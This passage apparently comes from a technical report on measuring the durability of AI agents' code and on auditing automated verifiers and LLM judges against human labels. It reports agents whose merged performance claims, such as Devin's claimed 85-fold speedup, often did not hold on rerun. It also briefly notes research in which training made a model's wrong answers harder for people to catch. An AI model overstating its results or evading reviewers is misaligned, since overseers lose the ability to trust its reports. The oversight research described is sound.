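| Every line, with third-party and generated files kept | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Requiring at least eight months of follow-up also raised Devin's line-by-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. The requirement removed the more recent pull requests, including the giant one. The ratio for the remaining code was just as high after only five months of follow-up, so the increase is not evidence that Devin's code deteriorates with age.

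### How the error bars decide the verdict on Devin

Programmers rarely change one line at a time. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass a formatting check. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this one decision as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors by repository, which accounts for the fact that lines in the same project tend to survive or be removed together. For Devin's line-by-line estimate, this made the standard error almost 50 times larger and widened the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.90 from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. The roughly 466,000 lines in that comparison, written by Devin and by people, are about as informative as 200 independent lines.

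Of the 22 analyses that compare Devin's code with human code across projects, 15 find that Devin's code changes sooner when lines are treated as independent, but only 3 do when standard errors are clustered by repository. To test whether 3 such results could arise by chance, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests 500 times and reran the analyses each time. About a third of the shuffles produced at least 3.

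The researchers found no difference in any of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code in the same project. This is weak evidence that Devin's code is as durable as human code, because only 31 projects contained both. With so few projects, the researchers could expect to detect a difference only if programmers changed Devin's lines less than a third as often, or more than three times as often, as human lines.

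The results for human-supervised agents are more consistent. With clustered standard errors, their code lasts longer in 24 of the 44 analyses, shows no significant difference in 19, and changes sooner in one, which uses the unreliable line-number method. The estimated ratio is below 1, indicating longer survival, in 42 of the 44.

One reason is that no single contribution dominates. Half of the human-supervised lines come from 40 pull requests, while half of Devin's come from 5, and lines in the largest human-supervised pull requests change about as often as the rest. Another is that 128 projects contain both human-supervised and human code. But the result comes mostly from Copilot, whose lines are about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code separately, the data are consistent with no difference. The size of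 the group's advantage also depends on the method, and it isn't statistically significant in the simplest line-by-line analysis.

### Why somebody changed the code

A change to code is evidence of poor quality only if it repaired something, so many studies sort later commits by purpose. Researchers usually have too many commits to read, so they have relied on rules that search commit messages for words such as "fix".

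Rahman and colleagues compared such rules with human labels on 618 commits and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. Three LLM classifiers reached 0.69 to 0.71, similar to the 0.68 between two people who labelled the same 100 commits. Running all three models on the full set of 5,303 commits cost about $47.

The keyword rules overcounted bug fixes. They classified 34% of the commits that modified human code as bug fixes, compared with 21% in the human labels. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines began with "fix:", so the rules counted it as a bug fix, although two of the three LLMs correctly classified it as an improvement to existing code. The rules also indicated that people modify Devin's code for different reasons than they modify human code, but neither the LLM labels nor the human labels confirmed this.

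A keyword-matching error in Rahman and colleagues' earlier work inflated the apparent share of preventive maintenance on agent code to 29.7%. The rules treated "auth" as a sign of security work, so they matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents often add to their commits. Matching only whole words reduced the share to 3.9%.

Better classifiers still make errors, so the researchers used the human labels to correct the LLMs' totals, much as the Rogan-Gladen method corrects a verifier's acceptance rate. After correction, only about a quarter of the commits that modified code were bug fixes, whether the code came from Devin, a human-supervised agent or a person.

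Agreement among the three LLMs was a useful guide to which commits a person should read. Unanimous labels matched the human label 86% of the time, compared with only 54% for labels chosen by a two-to-one majority.

### What the conflicting studies measured

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written lines changed at about the same overall rate as human-written lines in the same project (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But bug fixes and other corrective commits changed agent-written lines at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

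The raw totals show the opposite pattern, with 75.8% of agent lines surviving to the end of the study compared with 65.6% of human lines. Agent lines tended to be newer, so they had less time to change, and they were spread differently across projects.

Popescu and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, checked whether added lines were still intact after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the five agents, though the differences were small. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted later commits to the most heavily edited file in each pull request. Relative to the size of the original change, pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had fewer of these commits than human pull requests, while those from Codex and Devin had about as many.

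To find out how much of this disagreement was due to method, Rahman and colleagues applied approximate versions of these approaches to their own data:

| Study | What it counts | Published result | On Rahman and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Ratio of 1.11, no clear difference | 0.92, no clear difference |
| Xia and Miller | Corrective changes to a line | Ratio of 1.49 | 0.68 with keyword labels, 1.37 with LLM labels, neither clear |
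| Popescu and colleagues | Lines intact within three weeks | Human code lasts longest | Within projects, only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Kraishan | Later commits to one file in 90 days | Three agents below the human level | No agent differs once the analysis accounts for the project |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes in 30 days | Odds 1.62 times the human odds | No comparable outcome available |

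The second row is a reason to be cautious about the claim that agent code needs more bug fixes, but doesn't refute it. Xia and Miller's classifier used rules first and an LLM for unclear cases. It agreed almost perfectly with a person on 100 commits (kappa 0.94), so it was probably much better than the keyword rules that reversed the result.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also support the claim, finding that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix (interval 1.10 to 2.39) compared with human changes in the same projects over the same period. The absolute gap is small, at 3.7% of all agent changes and 2.3% of all human changes in that period. Part of the gap could come from working habits, because the method detects only fixes submitted as separate pull requests with a "fix" label. It would miss more human repairs if people tend to include them in their next feature.

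Kraishan reports that revert rates within 90 days of merging were 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for human-written code. Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from the human rate.

These figures have two limitations. The search flagged commits to the same file whose messages looked like reverts, so it could pick up the reversal of someone else's change, especially in a busy file. The human baseline came from 810 projects in which all five agents together had opened 9,750 pull requests. The Codex rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them came from projects with no human baseline, and Codex may have worked in projects where people revert less.

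The length of Claude Code's pull requests largely explains its low follow-up rate. Kraishan divides the number of later commits by the number of lines in the original change, and Claude Code's median is about a tenth of the human figure. But its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long. Without that division, the files it changed had only slightly less activity than those that people had changed.

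### Merge and rejection rates

The merge rate, the share of proposed changes that a project accepts, is available sooner than any measure of rework. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent-assisted ones and 58.5% of the others needed no revision.

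Merge rates vary so much between datasets that they are weak evidence about an agent in general. In Kraishan's data, projects had merged 59% of Claude Code's pull requests, 43% of Copilot's and 83% of Codex's. Some of the difference arises because developers reject work at different stages. A developer using Codex looks at the result before opening a pull request, so bad work can be discarded without appearing in the data. Copilot's agent works on an assigned issue and the developer reviews the result in the pull request, so a failure lowers its merge rate.

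If the person who launched the agent also accepts its work, a merge may show only that this person was satisfied. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Devin claimed to have made a scheduling function 85 times faster. The person who merged the change appears to have requested it. A colleague had approved the change, but nobody reported rerunning the measurement.

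Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen gave the claimed speedup, three gave less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered. Across 1,262 such fixes, the acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from about a third to 70%. The researchers found no such link between acceptance and the tests or measurements included with a fix. Maintainers may have good reason to trust an agent that has served them well, but the merge rate then partly measures the agent's reputation.

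Rejection is just as hard to interpret. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had rejected 46% of the bug fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. They read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes and could find no clear reason for about half. Another 53 (17%) had been closed automatically because nobody responded, and the same number had been rejected for implementation problems, failed tests or broken functionality.

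### What a low count can mean

A count of fixes misses not only faults that nobody notices or repairs, but also repairs that come after the study ends or that researchers fail to connect to the original change:

counted fixes = faulty changes × share noticed × share of those repaired in time × share of repairs linked

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and 200 are faulty. People notice half of the faults and repair 60% of those within 30 days, and researchers link 75% of the repairs to the changes that caused them. The researchers count 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 fixes, or 4.5% of changes, when the true defect rate is 20%. If people then pay less attention and notice only a quarter of the faults, the measured rate falls to about 2.3%, so the code appears to have half as many defects even though the true rate is still 20%.

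Code can have little rework and few reverts because it is good or because nobody reads it. Faults of style and structure, which led maintainers to reject many working patches in the SWE-bench experiment, may never prompt a fix.

Xia and Miller found that for every 10 percentage points more pull requests a project merged without review, its agent-written lines were changed about 6% more often relative to human-written ones. This suggests that some of the work skipped before merging has to be done later, so skipping review doesn't always hide problems. The finding is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

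Code can also survive because nobody uses it. A serious bug in an obscure export option might remain for years, while programmers rewrite a good login page every month to add features. The very large Devin pull request, with 4.8% of lines changed, could be solid work or could be code that nobody uses. Repositories don't record how often people run each piece of code, so a team would need usage data to tell the difference.

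Finally, the observation window may be too short. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 88.8% of human-supervised lines and 88.2% of Devin's were unchanged after 30 days, compared with 90.4% of human lines. The survival curves crossed after about 45 to 60 days, and agent code looked more durable for most of the remaining months. The early gap is too small to be statistically reliable, but a three-week study and a six-month study of the same code could give opposite impressions.

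### When agents maintain the code

A rework count means different things depending on who does the rework. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. Both findings can be true because verified fixes are a small part of all modifications. When an agent did modify agent code, it had nearly always written that code itself.

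Agents may be making a growing share of the changes to agent-written lines. They made nearly half of these changes in Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, but less than 10% in Rahman and colleagues' data, which end in 2025. The two studies identify agents differently, and Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained agent activity, so time may explain only part of the difference.

Xia and Miller also found that when agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a human commit the following month was corrective were about 9% higher. The agents' share of the code and the odds of a corrective commit could both have risen for other reasons as a project grew.

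As agents take over code maintenance, the share of faults noticed could rise or fall. An agent that scans the code every night will repair small faults that no person would have bothered with, which raises the count of repairs even if quality is unchanged. But an agent with the same blind spots as the code's author will miss the most serious misunderstandings, so repairs of important faults would fall even as repairs of trivial ones increased.

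Agents also make repairs faster. A person may keep clumsy code because rewriting it would take a day, whereas an agent can rewrite it in minutes. Line survival would then fall even if the old code was adequate. Reverts could become rarer, since asking an agent for a new fix may be easier than undoing its change.

Some apparent rework is the next step of the same job. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 commits in which Devin had modified its own code, and 14 continued the original task or moved to the next in a series. Across all of Devin's changes to its own code, the median delay after merging was 2.8 days, so a rework count restricted to the first week or two would include much of this continued work as evidence of poor quality. Most of the 20 Copilot commits they examined were later maintenance, so the same window would make Devin look worse by comparison.

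Unread code is a greater concern when agents also review and merge it. A merge is then another automated judgment, and a low revert rate may mean only that no human was in a position to object.

The comparison with human code is also becoming less reliable. Of the pull requests from the first half of 2025 that the dataset listed as human, about 5.5% showed visible signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Undetected AI help would raise that figure. As more developers use agents for most of their code, changes in the gap between "agent" and "human" rework will increasingly reflect which developers label their AI-written commits.

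## How calibration is checked and renewed

The team with 10,000 outputs measured its verifier's error rates once, using 500 human labels. Those rates can go out of date when the system, the tasks or the verifier changes, and the team can't tell from the verdicts alone. It has to repeat the measurement on current outputs, which this section calls an audit.

### One audit, step by step

1. Freeze the current version of the system and draw 500 of its outputs at random.
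2. Have qualified people judge them without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
3. Compare the two sets of judgements and calculate sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error.
4. Test whether either rate has changed since the last audit.
5. Keep the old calibration, replace it, or stop reporting a quality level until there are enough labels to support one.

The sample has to be new because, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, an audit sample that developers have used to modify a system can no longer serve as a fresh test of the modified version. Lonkar's scheme draws new audit and calibration samples for every frozen update, though so far only theory and a simulation support it.

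The sample also has to come from the current version of the system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three LLM judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If a new version took more steps to finish the same tasks, those judges could rate it much lower even though it succeeded just as often.

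If the test finds a change, the team should drop the old labels. If it finds none, the old error rates may still be out of date, because a test can easily miss a change that matters. If sensitivity falls from 0.96 to 0.93, for example, two audits of 500 would miss the change about half the time, and a Rogan-Gladen estimate based on the old rates would be 4 points too low. PPI++ with the 500 new labels doesn't have this problem, so the old calibration is mainly useful between audits.

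The last option, reporting no level at all, needs a rule for when to use it. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency that withholds the automated score unless at least one judge exceeds a macro F1 of 0.5 on human labels. (F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that are right with the share of cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the classes.) A judge that accepted everything would score 0.44 on the running example and fail this test. But the weaker judge from earlier sections would pass with 0.62, even though it misses three-quarters of all defects. A limit on the width of the final estimate's confidence interval would be a more useful rule for deciding whether to report a level.

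### What reviewing only rejections leaves out

Many teams would rather have people read the outputs that the verifier rejected, because that is where most of the defects are. This is a good way to find defects but a poor way to measure them. The table shows two ways the system could change:

| | Fewer defects | Subtler defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defective outputs | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
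| Outputs rejected | 1,147 | 1,120 |
| Rejected outputs that are defective | 800 | 800 |
| Accepted outputs that are defective | 533 | 1,200 |

Someone who read every rejected output would see almost the same thing in both cases, even though more than twice as many defects would reach users in the second.

Reviewing only disputed items leaves a similar gap. If two verifiers miss the same defect, they agree on the item and nobody reviews it. Likewise, if a team sends a senior reviewer only the items on which a verifier and a first human reviewer disagree, the senior reviewer won't see the defects that both missed.

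A team can still review a larger share of rejected outputs, as long as it also reviews some accepted ones and weights the results. Suppose it reads 250 of the 1,520 rejected outputs and 250 of the 8,480 accepted ones. It should find about 197 defects among the rejected outputs and 24 among the accepted ones. Without weighting, these counts would give a defect rate of 44% and a specificity of 0.89. But each rejected output in the sample represents 6.08 outputs, and each accepted one represents 33.92. The weighted estimates are therefore about 1,200 defects among rejected outputs and 800 among accepted ones, which gives the correct defect rate of 20% and specificity of 0.60.

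Ameur and colleagues use a general version of this calculation, in which every output can have its own chance of review:

estimate = average over all outputs of [prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of review]

The second term applies only to outputs that somebody reviewed. The formula works like PPI, but with unequal sampling. Every output must have a known, nonzero chance of review, a requirement that fails when people review only rejections.

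Oversampling rejections has a limited statistical benefit. The even split roughly halves the standard error of sensitivity because it includes many more wrongly rejected outputs, but it makes the estimate of overall quality slightly worse, with a standard error of 1.6 points compared with 1.4 for a purely random sample and PPI++. Most of the uncertainty in overall quality comes from how many defects the verifier accepted, and the even split includes fewer accepted outputs. The best split for estimating overall quality is about 400 accepted and 100 rejected, which is close to the roughly 424 and 76 in a random sample. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, uniform random auditing had only 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation.

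### How many reviews an audit needs

A random audit of 500 outputs contains about 100 defects. If specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40 between two such audits, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/100) = 0.069

The fall of 0.20 is then 2.9 standard errors, and the usual 5% test would detect it about 82% of the time. With 100 outputs per audit, there are only about 20 defects, so the same fall is 1.3 standard errors and the test would detect it about 25% of the time.

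For an 80% chance of detection, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of reviews needed in each audit is therefore:

reviews = 2.8² × [old rate × (1 − old rate) + new rate × (1 − new rate)] / (change² × defect share)

| Share of outputs that are defective | Specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40 | Specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 470 | 1,920 |
| 5% | 1,880 | 7,680 |
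| 2% | 4,700 | 19,200 |

At five minutes per review, the audit in the top-left cell takes about 39 hours, and the one in the last row of the same column takes about 390. A system with few defects therefore takes much longer to audit than one with many. An audit of 500 items would contain about 10 defects, and even the large fall in specificity would be less than one standard error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a random sample of 100 contains two defects and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

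Reviewing more rejections doesn't solve this. With 2% defects, the running example's verifier would reject 512 outputs, 120 of them defective, and accept 9,488, including 80 defective ones. If the team read 250 of each, it would find about 59 defects among the rejections but only about two among the accepted outputs. Each of those two would represent about 38 defects among all accepted outputs, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate of missed defects by about half.

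Teams can also build a test set with extra defects. Unsupported claims are uncommon in AI-written news answers, so *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) made them 20% of a test set of about 300 claims. Specificity measured on such a set can carry over to normal use if the extra defects resemble ordinary ones. The share of rejections that are right doesn't carry over, because it changes with the defect rate. For the verifier in the running example, it is 79% when a fifth of outputs are defective and 23% when 2% are.

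Comparing two similar versions of a system also takes many labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a comparison that would have needed 778 labelled tasks to resolve a 5-point difference without a judge, more than either of its task pools contained. It recommends using judge scores to decide which comparisons to audit, and publishing the judge's error rates separately for each version.

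### Recalibrating for a different kind of work

When a team starts using a judge on a new kind of task, it can reuse the old calibration, use some labels to test whether that calibration still works, or use them to fit a new one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* compared these options in September 2026. In eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, thirteen LLM judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answer generator and domain pair.

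In the main set of 448 transfers, a standard two-parameter correction called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter and mostly reduces overconfidence, did so in 13%. Fitting temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new domain lowered this to 9%. Much of the benefit came from using the simpler correction, and the intervals around 13% and 9% overlap heavily.

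Trying to prove that the old correction had failed was a much worse use of labels. The researchers' test, which allowed almost no false alarms, detected none of the failures with up to 256 labels in the new domain and only 13% with 1,024. The gap in answer accuracy between the two domains was also a weak warning sign. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

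Recalibration could also make decisions worse even when it improved the probabilities. Under a fixed rule of accepting any answer with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss by 44%. A team that recalibrates its scores should therefore also reconsider its cut-offs.

The experiment used mostly small judges, only 40 questions per domain, and automatic checks instead of human labels, so it isn't safe to assume that 16 labels are enough elsewhere. If 2% of items are defective, 16 labeled items would usually include no defects.

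### Checking continuously

A team that tests for change after every batch will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests is 64%. Cho and Sun (2026) show in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that the same problem affects an agent that keeps revising its work until a score passes a threshold. If every attempt at a task beyond the agent's ability has some minimum chance of passing by luck, a bad output will eventually get through.

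Always-valid tests control the false-alarm rate however often the team checks the results. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, the team could start with a stake of 1 and, for each human-labelled defect in turn, multiply the stake by 1.5 if the verifier missed the defect or by 2/3 if it caught it. If specificity is still 0.60, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so 20 is a suitable alarm level.

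The stake passes 20 when misses outnumber catches by eight. If specificity has been 0.40 from the start, this takes 40 defects on average, or about 200 reviews in the running example.

The same bet is slow to detect a later change. After 100 defects at the old specificity, catches would outnumber misses by about 20. If specificity then fell to 0.40, the team would need about 140 more defects, or 700 reviews, to reach the alarm. Changepoint tests avoid this delay by combining many bets that start at different times. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates such a test for companies that release some changes on offline scores alone and later audit a small share of them against real outcomes. The test had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, within the 5% allowed. That guarantee assumes the team knows the normal relationship between scores and outcomes, but in practice the team has to estimate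 it.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated the interval after each task. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value after every task in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence, whose intervals were wider.

That protection requires a stable target, such as one frozen agent working on independently drawn tasks. If a team pools 500 reviews from an old version that was right 80% of the time with 100 from a new version that is right 70% of the time, the estimate will be about 78%, which is not accurate for either version. The team has to start a new sequence at each release, and if releases are frequent, each sequence may end before its estimate becomes precise.

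A score can also move because the judge has changed. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. The overseen system can't affect those outputs, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A conventional rolling test raised alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

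These fixed outputs can't reveal a new kind of defect. In the earlier example of subtler defects, the verifier's scores on the old outputs wouldn't change while its specificity on new ones fell to 0.40. Li's monitor for the system itself wouldn't help, because it detects falling scores and the acceptance rate would rise.

### Two judges under regular maintenance

Meta uses LLM judges to evaluate chatbots that answer customers for businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes the company's first audit of these judges against carefully reviewed labels. The judges had been in use for over a year, and the measures for individual components looked acceptable. But the judges detected failures caused by the chatbot's own limitations no better than chance (Youden's J = −0.022).

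Meta then set up a regular cycle in which the judge and a first reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. A second reviewer settles disagreements after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Each disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. Over the next three audits, J rose to 0.22, then 0.33, then 0.55. Meta changed guidelines, judges and reviewer training over the same period, so it is unclear from these figures which change helped.

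The improvement then levelled off. Later, the reviewers' labels matched the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not as proof that the reviewers had become perfect. Perfect agreement is a reason to check whether the two sets of labels are still independent.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 explanations of why a service recommended something. The sample includes explanations that the LLM judge approved, sent for revision and dropped, so it can reveal where the judge was too lenient or too strict. The team compares how closely the judge and individual raters each agree with the majority human label. The judge stayed within the human range every week of a large trial, but reviewers repeatedly found failure patterns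 in the weekly samples that the agreement scores would not have flagged and that required changes to the scoring guide.

The acceptable range widens when raters disagree more, so the judge isn't penalised when a week's items are hard to rate. The range would presumably also widen if the raters became careless, which could hide a real decline in the judge's performance.

Both companies can sustain steady human review. Tan and colleagues warn that teams which evaluate after every small change may skip calibration and rely on the judge alone. Their three-week pilot produced about 40 human-reviewed outputs across four applications, or about ten per application. If a fifth of outputs were defective, reviewers would see about two defective outputs per application.

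### Planted errors

A team can plant outputs with known flaws in the verifier's normal work and count how many get through. If 2% of outputs are defective, 100 planted errors would measure specificity about as precisely as a random audit of 5,000 outputs, provided the planted errors were as hard to catch as real ones. Planted errors can also test human reviewers, and Meta puts unannounced conversations with known answers into its reviewers' queue.

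*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such tests. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with some law questions. They contain long solutions that experts have checked, and most of the flawed solutions come with notes on what is wrong. Some flaws are mistakes that models made, while people or models inserted others deliberately.

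Evaluators can use the notes to check whether a verifier found the actual error. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the first mistake. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%, although the experts disagreed considerably with one another. A verifier that rejects bad work without recognising the flaw may be relying on another clue, such as clumsy wording, and could fail once the system writes more smoothly.

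Recchia and colleagues caution that the flaws in their study may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained to win debates. They may also differ from ordinary defects. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones. If 2% of items are defective, a team using the planted rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula would estimate 1.3%. Planted errors are most useful as a warning, because a verifier that misses easy ones is unlikely to catch hard ones.

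### When the reviewers are the problem

Even a random audit measures the verifier's agreement with reviewers, who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose they miss 10% of defects and wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, independently of the verifier. In an audit of 500, they would call 110 outputs defective, and the verifier would have rejected about 55 of those. Its measured specificity would be 0.50, when the true value is 0.60. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the reviewers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the verifier's.

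By contrast, reviewers who can see the verifier's verdict make its specificity look too high. If they missed 12 of the 40 sample defects that the verifier had accepted, measured specificity would rise to 0.68 and the estimated defect rate would fall to 17.6%. Meta keeps the first review blind for this reason. The Singapore tool shows reviewers a suggested label but makes them choose a label instead of clicking "approve". Tan and colleagues did not test whether this stopped reviewers from simply following the suggestion.

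Reviewers also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade AI outputs and build automated checks from their grades. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed those criteria, an effect the researchers called criteria drift. In a task of extracting names from tweets, two participants first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One gave bad grades to outputs they didn't believe were bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades.

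If reviewers become stricter between audits, the verifier can appear to be getting worse. Suppose they now reject 40 of the 400 outputs they would have accepted last time. The verifier had accepted about 38 of those, so its measured specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.44, although neither the verifier nor the system has changed. A team can check whether reviewers' standards have shifted by mixing some outputs from the previous audit into the new one and having people grade them again without seeing the old labels.

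Clearer instructions can improve agreement between reviewers. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying news sources, agreement between experts rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. New experts using the final guidelines on different material reached 0.83. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs raise questions nobody had considered. A team that revises its guidelines should expect to relabel at least part of its old sample before comparing audits.

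### Testing reviewers who know less than the system

The hardest case is work that the reviewers can't judge well, however carefully they read it. Researchers study this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to produce reliable answers using the model and any oversight method they choose, without help from the experts. The experts then check the answers. The aim is to find methods that non-experts can trust when no expert is available.

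Anthropic ran an early test in 2022, using published answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered either exam questions from many subjects or questions about a story of around 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to look through. In one condition, they could talk to a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---:|---:|
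| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but fell well short of the experts. They were also overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Several found it safer to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, which fits an earlier finding by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that people work less effectively with an AI when they see its answer first.

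The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which strategies worked, and because all the questions were multiple choice. Anthropic also excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well without help. The researchers did not consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

Later work has used more realistic tasks and has also raised doubts about how reliable the experts' judgments are. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to non-experts who describe the software they want in ordinary language and can't review the resulting code. Wen and colleagues found that training could make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch, although their training setup had serious faults. Recchia and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested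 beat a single clinician at judging AI-written medical reasoning. The best model had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for the clinician.

A group of clinicians had set the reference answers for that test, and a panel might have done better than one person. In a separate test on surgery, three clinicians voting together did about as well as the best model. An audit in such a field may therefore need several experts to review each output, which would multiply the cost of every sample size in the table above.
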